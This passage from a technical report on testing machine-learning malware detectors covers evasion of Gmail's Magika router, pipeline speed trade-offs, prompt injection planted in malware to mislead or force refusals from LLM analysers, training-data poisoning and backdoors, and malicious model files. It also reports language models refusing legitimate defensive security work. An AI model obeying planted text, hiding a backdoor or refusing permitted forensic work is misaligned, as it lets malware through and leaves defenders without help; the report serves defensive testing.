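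Crashes accounted for half of SLIFER's misses. If the emulator fails and no other component has raised an alarm, the pipeline passes the file as harmless. Treating those files as malicious would have raised detection from 86% to 93%. In a version with retuned thresholds, however, the same policy raised the false-positive rate on one set of programs from 6% to 27%. Researchers who test a single model often discard the files it can't process. A product has to classify those files too, so the developer needs to test which malicious files get through when processing fails.

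Extra layers also add false alarms. The rules in the 2025 experiment wrongly flagged 0.96% of harmless test files, and no threshold could lower that figure, because a rule either matches or doesn't. If customers tolerate 1%, the model can wrongly flag only 0.04% of harmless files beyond those the rules already flag.

### The model that routes Gmail's attachments

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published in October 2025 by Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, examines Magika, a model that identifies file types but does not determine whether a file is malicious. Gmail first compares an attachment with known signatures. If nothing matches, Magika and some older detectors identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner specialised for that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs.

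Gmail saves money by using a model, Magika, to identify each attachment's file type and route it to the matching specialised scanner. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week, far too many for every specialised scanner to examine each one. The paper estimates that the model sends Office document scanners several million files a day that they would otherwise have missed. This improved security on ordinary mail, but if the model mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF scanner may never scan it.

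Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. A neural network turns them into a probability for each file type. Google had published the model. Nasr and colleagues sent files through Gmail and compared the behaviour, which confirmed that Gmail was running the model with the same parameters. Anyone who downloaded Magika could therefore run a white-box attack on part of Gmail.

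The researchers first took 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised, and used a gradient-guided search to choose which bytes to change. Magika misidentified 90% of the files after five bytes were changed, and over half after fewer than three. The researchers ignored whether the changed files still opened and had chosen the files by format, so the 90% measures file-type errors rather than missed malware.

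The researchers then required the files to stay valid, so the search could change only bytes that the format leaves free, such as those in comments. They tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. Changing 13 bytes still fooled Magika on 90% of files, and changing more fooled it on all of them. The test set has ten files of each format, so this result is based on about 70 files. The researchers confirmed that malware still did its harm in the files used for their proof of concept, but did not confirm this across all seven formats.

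Getting malware through Gmail took more than fooling Magika. Gmail rejects files with a Windows program extension as soon as a user tries to attach them, and it appears to send any file whose name ends in .pdf to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. Nasr and colleagues therefore removed the extension from a malicious PDF. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that signatures wouldn't stop it, and they also altered it to mislead older file-type detectors. Gmail delivered the file to their second account. It opened normally on Ubuntu Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have had to restore the extension first.

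One delivered file shows that the route existed but does not establish a success rate. The most useful control would be the same PDF with its extension removed and its other bytes unchanged. If Gmail had delivered that too, the attack on Magika would have contributed nothing. The paper says Gmail would detect such a file, but reports no separate result for it.

Attackers can exploit routing without computing a gradient. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) deals with files that are valid in two formats at once. If a product recognises only one format, it may extract the wrong features or compare the file with the wrong signatures.

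### Finding the dependency before release

By September 2024 Magika had been running in Gmail for more than six months, so the 2025 study tested a live product. Fratantonio and colleagues had already warned that attackers could use the published model to find small changes that would fool it, and that making it resistant would take significant work. A developer who read that warning before release could have checked how much of the product's security depended on the model.

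The cheapest check needs no attack. The tester lists every component that decides where a file goes or whether anything scans it, then forces each one to give wrong answers and measures how much malware the product still catches. If the router sends a share *r* of malicious files to the wrong scanner, the product's detection rate is

*D* = (1 − *r*) · *d*ᵣ + *r* · *d*ᵥ,

where *d*ᵣ and *d*ᵥ are the detection rates of the right and wrong scanners. Suppose these are 95% and 20%. With ordinary mail the router errs on 1% of files, and the product detects 94.25%, so nobody notices a problem. If an attacker raises the error to 90%, detection falls to 27.5%. The gap between *d*ᵣ and *d*ᵥ shows how far the product depends on the router, even if nobody yet knows how to fool it.

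A developer can compare the product's model files with public ones in minutes, and in Gmail's case this would have revealed that attackers had white-box access. The developer should then modify files to fool the router while keeping them valid, and send them through the full product by every route a customer's files can take. For email, this includes sending attachments with the correct extension, a wrong extension and no extension. A test that used only correctly named PDFs would have missed Gmail's problem, because the extension rule would have sent them all to the right scanner.

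### Defending the router

Nasr and colleagues next asked what would happen if Gmail kept its own version of Magika private, so that an attacker would need a transfer attack. They assumed the attacker knows the public design, the training method and the defence, and has similar data. The table shows how five defences performed.

| Defence | Against a limited attacker | Against a better-equipped attacker |
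|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same design from a new random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes | More substitutes bring success close to that of a direct attack |
| Use a different network design | Attacker must change more bytes | A varied set of substitutes improves the attack |
| Read bytes from secret positions in the file | Success falls sharply | Over 90% success with a large set of substitutes, up to 4,096 |
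| Train on altered files | Helps against changes no larger than those used in training | Near 100% success with larger changes |
| Make the public model's gradients unlike the private model's | Success falls | Substitutes trained the same way undo much of the benefit |

Most of these defences had little effect on accuracy on ordinary files, but training on altered files reduced it from 99% to 97% when the training files had up to 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% with 15. Even the smaller drop would cause a service that sorts billions of files to misclassify many harmless and malicious ones.

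Gmail adopted a defence from cryptography. Before the private model reads its 1,536 bytes, a program divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with a secret key. The scrambling is one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that normally applies at least ten. The private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker can train substitutes with other keys, but each key scrambles the bytes differently, so a change that misleads the substitutes seldom misleads the private model.

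Using a single round is a compromise. In standard AES, changing one byte alters four bytes of its block after one round and all 16 after two. More mixing leaves similar files with less in common, and the model's accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added rounds. They also scrambled each block separately, so the same 16 bytes always give the same result, because linking the blocks, as many uses of AES do, reduced accuracy too much. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

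An attacker with 512 substitutes, each with its own key, then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The attack that succeeded 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes had the model's parameters, and this one did not. A fairer comparison is with a retrained private model that reads unscrambled bytes, where a large set of substitutes did almost as well as a direct attack. Some of these successes may also be ordinary errors, since enough random changes can confuse the model.

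The protection depends on keeping the key secret. An attacker who obtained the key and the model's parameters could still attack the model directly, and one who could send enough test files to Gmail might not need either. Replacing a leaked key would also be slow, because a model trained on input scrambled with one key wouldn't work on input scrambled with another and would have to be retrained. Training the original Magika took almost seven days on one machine.

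### When is a component strong enough?

Nasr and colleagues did not try to make Magika impossible to fool, which nobody has managed for a comparable neural network. They wanted to make it hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences. If *C*(*r*) is the cost of getting malware through by route *r*, the product's resistance is

*C* = min *C*(*r*) over all routes *r*.

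Suppose fooling the router takes ten hours of work and writing a PDF that the PDF scanner misses takes 100. Improving the router until fooling it takes 1,000 hours raises the product's resistance only to 100 hours, and further work on the router is wasted until someone improves the scanner.

This is a sensible aim for a developer with limited time, but it requires estimates of how much effort an attacker would need for the other routes. The 2025 study showed that the router had become much harder to fool with transfer attacks. It gave no comparable estimates for getting past Gmail's signatures or specialised scanners, so it doesn't show whether the router is still the weakest part.

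The researchers acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Most common binary formats leave room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of a file, so a program that can change five bytes can usually change 50. Before release, a developer could compare the routes better by giving testers the same number of days on each and recording what they achieve.

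### Publishing a model that is in use

Publishing Magika gave attackers the parameters of a model that Gmail relied on, but it also brought benefits. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports over a million downloads a month and support for more than 200 file types, and outside developers have contributed fixes. Nasr and colleagues add that open release lets security researchers find weaknesses. Their study is weak evidence for this, since they all worked at Google or Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission and help.

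Google still publishes Magika but no longer runs the public version in Gmail. In July 2026 the tool was still routing files for Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing, which warns users about dangerous sites, according to Google's project page, *Magika*. The code for the scrambling defence is also public, and only the key and the private model need to stay secret.

Keeping a private version does not remove all the risk. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that releasing a small version of a model for users' devices makes the version on the company's servers easier to attack. As a defence, they proposed making the two models' gradients differ, but this gave Magika only limited protection. They also left open whether releasing several slightly different versions increases the risk. A developer who publishes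 regular updates should therefore repeat the transfer test with all the public versions together.

### What a faster pipeline costs

Gmail uses routing because thorough scanning is slow, and Windows malware detectors face the same problem. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (September 2026), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues measured how much saving time weakens security. Their detector, OBELISK, has three layers: signatures, a tree model, and a neural network that analyses an emulator's report of the program's behaviour. They compared 37 versions, each set to a false-positive rate of about 1%.

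In the standard version, any file that the signatures don't settle and the tree model doesn't flag goes to the emulator. That includes most harmless programs, so the average file takes at least four seconds. The faster versions add a second, lower threshold, and a file passes immediately if the tree model's estimated probability that it is malicious is at or below that threshold. In the most aggressive version, the threshold was 3.7%.

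That version also trained each model only on files that the earlier layers had not settled. This cut the emulator reports used in training from 67,611 to 3,373. At about 8.1 seconds per report, producing them would take under eight hours instead of roughly 150. This version still detected about 96% of ordinary malware and was roughly ten times faster in use than the standard version, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and speed would choose it.

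Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious files in several ways and counted a file as missed if any altered copy got through. These attacks reversed the ranking, making the standard version the most robust against almost every kind of attacker and the versions trained on filtered data the least. Attackers can bypass the last layer by getting a file's score below the lower threshold. Even when files did reach that layer, the network trained on 3,373 reports stopped almost none of them. A cut-off of about 0.3% was a better compromise, with average detection under attack less than 10% below the standard version's.

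In OBELISK, every version had the signature rules, and training on less data reduced robustness. The 2025 experiment on signature rules had seemed to favour training on filtered data, but only the model trained on filtered data had rules in front of it, so the rules probably explain its advantage over the unfiltered model.

The attacker's knowledge of the signatures mattered as much as the design. In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker could avoid them. Many products store their signatures on customers' computers, where an attacker can extract them, so it is safer to plan with the lower figure.

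Attacks also slowed the product, even when they failed. Padding makes files larger, and altered files that get past the early layers trigger the slow emulator. A test of the whole product should therefore record processing time under attack as well as detection. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could overload a detector this way.

Real attackers could do better than these tests suggest. Ponte and colleagues tuned their files against substitutes or the early layers and then tried them on the full detector, because waiting for the emulator after every attempt would have taken too long. They also left out files that the emulator couldn't process, which had accounted for half of SLIFER's misses. They recommend the standard version when customers can wait several seconds per file, and the 0.3% cut-off with filtered training when no single constraint dominates.

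## Testing detectors that use large language models

Some products now include a large language model that reads suspicious material and writes a judgement in ordinary language. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites VirusTotal's Code Insight, which summarises what code does, and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender, which analyses files for security teams. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) concerns models that check the small programs customers run on the company's network. Vendors also sell language models for sorting security alerts, according to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*.

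Scripts and emails are text, so a model can read them directly. The raw bytes of a compiled program usually exceed the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. The product therefore first extracts the readable parts, such as text strings, file details and the system functions the program calls. It can also run a decompiler, which turns machine code back into approximate source code. In setups that Check Point Research described in 2025, the model operates such tools itself.

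A language model receives the product's instructions and the attacker's file through the same channel, as text, so unlike a tree model, it might follow instructions it finds in the file. Placing instructions in material that a model will later process is called indirect prompt injection. This is easy to do in a script because the attacker can put the instructions in a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. The attacker therefore avoids most of the work of keeping altered malware functional.

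Planted text can cause three failures:

- the model follows an instruction or believes a false claim, and returns a clean verdict;
- the text touches on a subject that the model's safety rules forbid, and the model refuses to analyse the file;
- a flood of irrelevant text pushes the malicious code out of the context window, or makes the model overlook it.

### Planted text in real malware

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, surveyed 84 samples from four malware families for the security company Cisco Talos. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, falsely states that the script only generates prime numbers and therefore needs no analysis. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different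 actors.

The comment addresses AI systems by name, so its intent is plain, but it is less clear how much these attackers know about their victims. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one planted text to an instructor who trains red teams, then found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers. Someone who pastes in a ready-made comment may not know whether the target uses a language model.

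According to Fetterman, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The method can therefore work, but these tests don't show that any customer's product let malware through.

In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script installs further malware, and one of its comments contains a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET infers that the group wanted a language model to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. This inference is reasonable because the comment has no other function. ESET also infers that the group expected the target's defences to include AI, but a comment is so easy to add that the group may have included it just in case. ESET names no product that refused to analyse the script or classified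 it as clean.

In June, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) had already described spyware carrying text about nuclear and biological weapons. Other attackers have tried to make the analysis fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes a backdoor containing 38 fake system messages about memory errors, expired credentials and similar faults, apparently to make an AI agent stop its analysis. ESET also mentions a JavaScript package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, to fill the context window.

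### False claims work better than orders

Cloudflare began its study after finding customer scripts with thousands of lines of notices telling AI reviewers that the code was safe. Its researchers took 100 scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive, inserted between one and 1,000 such comments, and submitted the modified scripts to seven models in 18,400 calls. Twenty comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. At 1,000 comments, detection rates rose for several models, including one of the strongest, which flagged 76% of the scripts, up from 67%.

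The study concludes that planted comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. The average detection rate was 53.3% for such files, compared with 67.3% for unaltered scripts. It reached 99% when comments made up more than a quarter of the file. File size may explain much of this pattern. A few comments make up a smaller share of a large file, and the models missed most of the largest files with or without comments. They caught nearly all small files, which are also the easiest to fill with comments. In one size group, adding 20 comments even raised detection by 4.9 percentage points.

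Choi and colleagues tested a more elaborate deception on Windows malware. They added a block of text that never runs, which described the file as part of a real security product and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious behaviour. They also changed details such as the file's date to fit the story. Before these changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of their 50 malicious files as malicious. Afterwards, it labelled 30 of those 35 benign. When they planted direct orders to the model instead, it labelled none of the 35 benign, so a developer who tested only with orders would have concluded that the model was safe from planted text.

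Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, labelled none of the 35 altered files benign, but they rated 25 and 15 of them, respectively, as less than malicious, usually as "suspicious". Some may have had that rating before they were altered, because Choi and colleagues selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts. A lower rating matters if the product blocks only files rated malicious, or if analysts deal with those first. The tester should therefore decide which ratings count as evasions based on what the product does with each one.

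Choi and colleagues added an instruction warning the model that text and file details come from the attacker and that any claims in them need checking. Benign verdicts from Gemini fell from 29 of 35 to 15, which was still too many. They recommend that ordinary software first check such claims, for example by verifying the file's digital signature, and give the model a list of those it confirmed. Because all their files were malicious, the experiment doesn't show how many genuine security programs a warned model would wrongly flag.

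Attackers can also improve planted text by trial and error. A separate paper with the same name, *ALIBI* (2026), tested four systems that look for vulnerabilities in source code. An AI agent wrote misleading comments and revised them after seeing the detector's reasoning, which made the attack more successful. A product that shows its full explanation to anyone who submits a file gives attackers the same help.

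### Refusals, with and without planted text

Language models sometimes decline security work even when nobody has planted text to make them refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused, or answered too vaguely to be useful, in 12.2% of cases, and in 34.3% of those involving malware analysis. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the student's authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those mentions, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A developer who writes "you are an authorised security tool" into a product's instructions should check that this doesn't increase refusals.

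Newer models still refuse such work. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that the AI company Hugging Face tried to investigate a break-in in July 2026 with its main cloud model, which refused the forensic request. Switching to a model with downloadable weights delayed the company's response. No attacker had planted text to cause the refusal.

Planted text may not be the most effective trigger for refusals. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to deobfuscate harmless JavaScript programs. False comments and text about weapons had no effect on its analysis, but readable functions that behaved like malware led to refusals in all three repeated runs. With one harmless program, the model also refused all five requests that presented the task as security work, but none of five plain requests. These are small samples, and the scoring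 counted words such as "malware" as signs of refusal, so some warnings may have counted as refusals. Still, a model that ignores a comment like GuardBreaker's may refuse because of the malicious code it is supposed to examine.

Some models react to planted text. In a pilot test, *Acoda* (2026) placed a clearly labelled example of an attack inside code that never runs. Two small programming models each refused in some, but fewer than half, of their 30 runs. A developer can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

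### Code lost in a large file

File size had a greater effect in Cloudflare's experiment than any planted comment. The models caught nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes, but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. None of the models could process those largest files whole, because even the largest context window held only about 2.8 megabytes. Cloudflare also saw models overlook malicious code that did fit in the window, but the figures for the largest files don't show how many misses were due to this and how many to truncation.

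A detector that uses a large language model can miss malicious code in a long file because the model overlooks it or because the product removes it before the model receives the file. To tell these failures apart, a tester can take a small script that the model detects and surround it with harmless library code. If detection falls while the whole file still fits in the model's context window, the model is overlooking code it has received. Once the file exceeds that limit, the tester moves the malicious part to the beginning, middle and end to find out which parts the product drops. The product should also record what it left out, because a clean verdict applies only to the code the model received.

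Time and money also limit these detectors. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) reports that heavily disguised code greatly increased the time and cost of analysis by Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports that disguises exploiting the context window or a spending cap were cheap and quick to develop. The test set should therefore include files likely to exhaust the product's context window, time or budget.

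### Paired samples and repeated runs

The tester measures the effect of planted text by comparing the detector's results for each malicious file and for a copy that contains the text. A third version, with the same amount of neutral text in the same place, shows whether the meaning matters or any added text has the same effect. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, Windows Defender stopped detecting 10 of 39 files after the planted cover story was added. Defender doesn't interpret the story, so the addition had apparently disrupted the file patterns it looks for.

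Tests should also include harmless files with the same kinds of comments added. Cloudflare's 99% detection rate for files full of comments could mean that the models detected an attempt at deception, or that they flag any file with that many comments. All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the results fit either explanation. Legitimate software may contain instructions for AI tools, and blocking it for that reason would be a false positive.

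Testers also have to run each file through the model several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Cisco Talos recommends testing with the exact prompts and tools that analysts will use, and recording how consistent the answers are and how many are usable. After testing 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings, it found that more reasoning sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. The developer therefore has to test again after changing the reasoning setting.

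The tester should report results per file as well as overall, because the overall rate does not show whether repeating the question would help. Suppose planted text produces a clean verdict in 35% of runs. If every file has a 35% chance of getting a clean verdict on each run, and the runs are independent, taking the majority of three answers reduces the failures to about 28%. If 35% of the files get a clean verdict every time and the rest never do, taking the majority does not reduce the failures.

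Choi and colleagues note that when a model runs on another company's servers, that company can change it and users cannot control this. A test result may therefore go out of date even though the developer has changed nothing. Running a small fixed set of these paired files every day would give early warning of such changes.

### What the product does without an answer

Testers need to count wrong verdicts, refusals, timeouts and unreadable answers separately because they have different causes and remedies. When a script contained 1,000 comments, two of Cloudflare's strongest models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare's 99% figure excludes malformed answers, so it covers only cases where the model gave a usable verdict.

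If *w* is the share of malicious files that the model wrongly calls clean, *n* the share for which it gives no usable answer, and *a* the share of those unanswered files that the product then lets through, the share it misses is

*M* = *w* + *n* · *a*.

Suppose planted text raises the share of malware that the detector wrongly clears (*w*) from 5% to 6%, and the share it leaves unanswered (*n*) from 3% to 42%. A product that passes every unanswered file would then miss 48% of the malware instead of 8%. A product that holds those files for another check would miss 6% instead of 5%, but it would have to run that check on 42% of the malware instead of 3%.

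The value of *a* depends on ordinary code. To measure it, the tester replaces the model with a stand-in that returns a refusal, an empty answer, a badly formatted answer or nothing at all, and sends files through the whole product. The product should pass every file to another scanner or a person and mark none as clean. The test should also include real refusals, since a program that looks for a fixed phrase may not recognise a politely worded one. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may fail silently and report the task as complete.

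Sending every refused file to a human reviewer causes a delay, and Cisco Talos points out that an attacker can use that time to complete the attack. An attacker could also plant refusal triggers in thousands of worthless files to fill the review queue. The tester should therefore send a large batch of such files with a dangerous one among them, and measure how long the dangerous file waits for review. Bianco recommends monitoring refusal rates and keeping a fallback model ready. The fallback needs the same tests, because text that makes the main model refuse may also make the fallback refuse.

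## Checking training data, model files and software libraries

An attacker can compromise a product before its model is finished. Poisoned files can enter the training data, a downloaded model can carry hidden code, and a faulty library can corrupt the scores. The developer has to check each of these separately from evasion testing, because a model with a backdoor can do well in every evasion test.

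### How poisoned files get in

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) explains why security vendors still depend on public feeds of files labelled by antivirus products, even though attackers can submit files to these feeds. A good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones and the output of different compilers. Vendors may add a smaller set of files they have vetted themselves, but they receive far too many files to vet them all.

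An attacker can control training labels, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. Severi and colleagues had assumed otherwise. Antivirus products often look for short signatures, while a learned model weighs features of the whole file. A small change can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict but leave the features almost the same. If a developer trains on the altered file and uses the wrong verdict as its label, the model may learn to misjudge the original. An attacker can use this to get malware passed as harmless or another company's program flagged as malicious.

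Yang and colleagues tested the attack on eight detectors, using labels from 13 antivirus products. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and added 100 slightly different altered copies of each to the training data, so each program's copies made up 0.06% of the set. The detectors then misclassified 92.08% of the original programs on average. All 6,000 copies made up 3.7% of the data, an amount that would be hard to add to a feed unnoticed. But when the researchers targeted a single program, either the WannaCry ransomware or a harmless component of Kaspersky's antivirus, 100 copies were enough to fool all eight detectors.

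They also submitted altered files to VirusTotal. The average number of products that flagged the harmless programs rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the five needed for a malicious label in EMBER2024. For malware the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so those files would still have been labelled correctly. The attack that gets harmless software labelled malicious is therefore a practical threat to anyone who trains on VirusTotal's verdicts, but the reverse attack worked only in the laboratory.

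### Checking samples and labels

The first defence is a provenance record of each file's hash, where and when the developer obtained the file, and who or what labelled it. The developer can use the record to give public submissions less weight than vetted files, and to remove everything from a source that turns out to be compromised, though the record doesn't detect poisoning.

In a label audit, the developer sends some files to a sandbox or an analyst and compares the results with the labels. If a share *q* of the files has poisoned labels, a random audit of *n* files finds at least one with probability

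1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

When *q* is 0.06%, auditing 1,000 files gives a 45% chance of finding at least one mislabelled file, and auditing 5,000 gives a 95% chance. But a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. Yang and colleagues recommend focusing on files that antivirus products disagree about, files near the labelling threshold and files whose labels change abruptly. This is a better use of analysts' time, but it would have missed the half of their own attack that used altered malware, because that malware was labelled harmless only if all 13 products agreed it was harmless.

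Duplicate checks target this attack more directly, because it needs many similar copies. The copies have different hashes, so the developer has to group files by similar structure or features and limit how many from each group enter the training set. The attack's average success fell from 92% to 56% when it used five copies of each program instead of 100, so a strict limit would weaken the attack but not stop it. The developer can also search for nearly identical files with opposite labels, which the attack creates.

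Outlier filters discard files whose features look unusual for their label. Yang and colleagues tried five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of files in each class, and a defence that divides the data among five models and combines their votes. The poisoning attack still succeeded 82% to 87% of the time. The poisoned files were valid programs that closely resembled ordinary ones, so they seldom stood out. Dividing the data probably helped little because each of the five models received about the same share of poisoned files.

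Another common check is to train the model with and without a new batch of data, and reject the batch if it lowers accuracy on trusted files held out of training. This should catch crude poisoning, such as the early attack that made a spam filter unusable, but it is much less likely to catch an attack on a few chosen files. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 97.43% to 97.28% at worst. Even if a test set of 200,000 files contained all 60 targets, misclassifying every one would lower accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

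A watch list would be more sensitive. The developer lists the files whose verdicts matter most, such as its own programs, widely used software and well-known malware, and compares their verdicts before and after every retraining. This attack changes the verdict on an unaltered file, so the comparison would reveal the change if that file was on the list.

### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

A watch list won't reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model can judge every ordinary file correctly. Let *F* be a model trained on clean data, *F*ᵦ the backdoored model, *x* a malicious file that *F* detects, and *x*ᵦ the same file with the attacker's pattern, or trigger, added. The attacker wants

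*F*ᵦ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) and *F*ᵦ(*x*ᵦ) = harmless.

Accuracy tests check only the first condition.

Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor in a LightGBM malware classifier trained on 600,000 files from EMBER. They set eight features to chosen values in 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training set. The labels stayed correct, so a label audit would not have caught the changes. They then gave the same feature values to malware that a clean model detected. The backdoored model detected less than 3% of it on average, while its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1%.

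The 3% figure is a worst case, because the researchers could set any feature. When they used only the 17 features that their tool could change in real Windows programs, the backdoored model still caught about 56% of the malware with the trigger. The tool also damaged some files, and only 61% to 66% of the malware it had successfully modified still behaved maliciously in sandbox tests.

They then tried to find the poisoned files by running an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags items that are easy to separate from the rest, on the 32 most important features. For two kinds of trigger, it found all 6,000 poisoned files but also flagged about 11,000 clean ones. Retraining without the flagged files restored detection to 99%. For a third trigger, made from values that often occur together in real harmless programs, it found only 204 poisoned files. That trigger was weaker, and the model still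 caught 83% of the malware that carried it. In 2020, attackers therefore seemed to have to choose between a strong backdoor and a well-hidden one.

By October 2026 that choice had become much easier. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) again poisoned 1% of the training files but compared more ways of choosing the trigger's values. They used EMBER and the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024.

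| Values in the trigger | Attack success rate, EMBER / EMBER2024 | Poisoned files found, EMBER / EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare ones | 97.9% / 99.1% | 100% / 100% |
| High ones within the normal range | 93.7% / 92.7% | 6.3% / 29.1% |
| Ones that occur together and have little influence on the clean model | 79.3% / 98.9% | 1.1% / 10.3% |

The last column gives the results for an isolation forest set to discard 2% of the files. Discarding files at random would have found about 2% of the poisoned files, so on EMBER the filter did no better than chance against the last kind of trigger. Two other filters also did worse on the stealthier triggers. One found 27% to 44% of the poisoned files, and the other found less than 10%.

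These attacks worked so well partly because Utomo and colleagues poisoned harmless files that resembled malware. When they chose harmless files at random from EMBER2024, no trigger succeeded more than about 17% of the time. They also altered only lists of features, so attackers may find the best triggers hard to reproduce in real programs. Poisoning 1% of the training data would also take many files, 26,000 in EMBER2024's full training set of 2.6 million.

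A developer can test how well its checks work by planting backdoors in a copy of the training data, one that uses rare values and another that blends in with normal data. The developer runs the usual filters, retrains the model on the remaining data, and measures how often malware carrying each trigger evades detection. A filter that finds only the backdoor with rare values offers little protection against a careful attacker.

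### Model files that run code

Many developers start from a pretrained model downloaded from a public hub such as Hugging Face. The most common format for these models is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can import a library and call its functions. Loading the file runs these instructions, so a malicious model can take over the developer's computer before anyone has tested the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a three-month search of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models.

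Most file scanners look for such instructions by comparing the functions a file calls with a list of forbidden or permitted ones, without loading the file. *PickleBall* (2025) describes two ways around a list of forbidden functions: using a harmful function that the list omits, or reaching a forbidden one through a permitted library. A scanner that loads the model and monitors its behaviour detected the second method, but only after the harmful code had run, so it is safe to use only on an isolated machine. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports a test of four scanners on 133 malicious pickle files. Several of the scanners missed nearly all of the files.

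Results from July 2026 are no better. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, tested five tools on 3,000 malicious models and 3,000 harmless ones.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Reads the file and checks function calls | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Reads the file and checks function calls | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Reads the file and analyses it more strictly | 3,000 | 2,834 |
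| PyTorch's restricted loader | Refuses functions that are not on a short list | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and records its behaviour | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling detected every malicious model but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so its detections are of little use. Pradhan and colleagues made the malicious models from three attacks with 20 pieces of malicious code each, so the models were less varied than one might expect from their number. One attack works only if the developer installs a tampered package, and the other two work only if the developer switches off PyTorch's restricted loader. A developer who leaves the loader on and refuses extra packages would stop all three, but would also be unable to use some legitimate models, whose publishers tell users to switch the loader off.

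Safer formats avoid storing instructions. Some hold only the model's parameters, so the developer must get the network's code elsewhere and check it too. ONNX, a format that works across many tools, describes a model as a graph of predefined operations. Digregorio and colleagues consider it unlikely that an ONNX file could run arbitrary code, but some models can't be converted to the format. The standard format for tree models made with the XGBoost library contains no executable code.

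A file format that looks like plain data can still be dangerous if the program that loads it has security flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras, a popular library for neural networks, and Skops, which saves models from the scikit-learn library. Both store a model's description as text and offer loading methods meant to be secure, yet each flaw let a crafted file run code. In one case, Keras ignored its "safe mode" setting without warning when it loaded an older type of file. Keras has since fixed this, but Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regards safe mode as a security boundary. The researchers also found that attackers could get files exploiting such flaws past Hugging Face's scanners. Testers should therefore load unfamiliar models on an isolated machine, whatever their format.

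Cryptographic signing detects whether someone has swapped or altered a model after the developer approved it. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. The build system, and later the product, checks the signature before loading the file. Any change to the file makes the check fail. But the check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it. An attacker who steals the key can also sign a malicious model.

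The approval before signing therefore matters as much as the signature. Microsoft recommends keeping a central registry of each model's origin, scan results and approvals. It also recommends having different people develop, review and deploy a model, so that no single person can put a tampered model into production.

### Bugs in the code around the model

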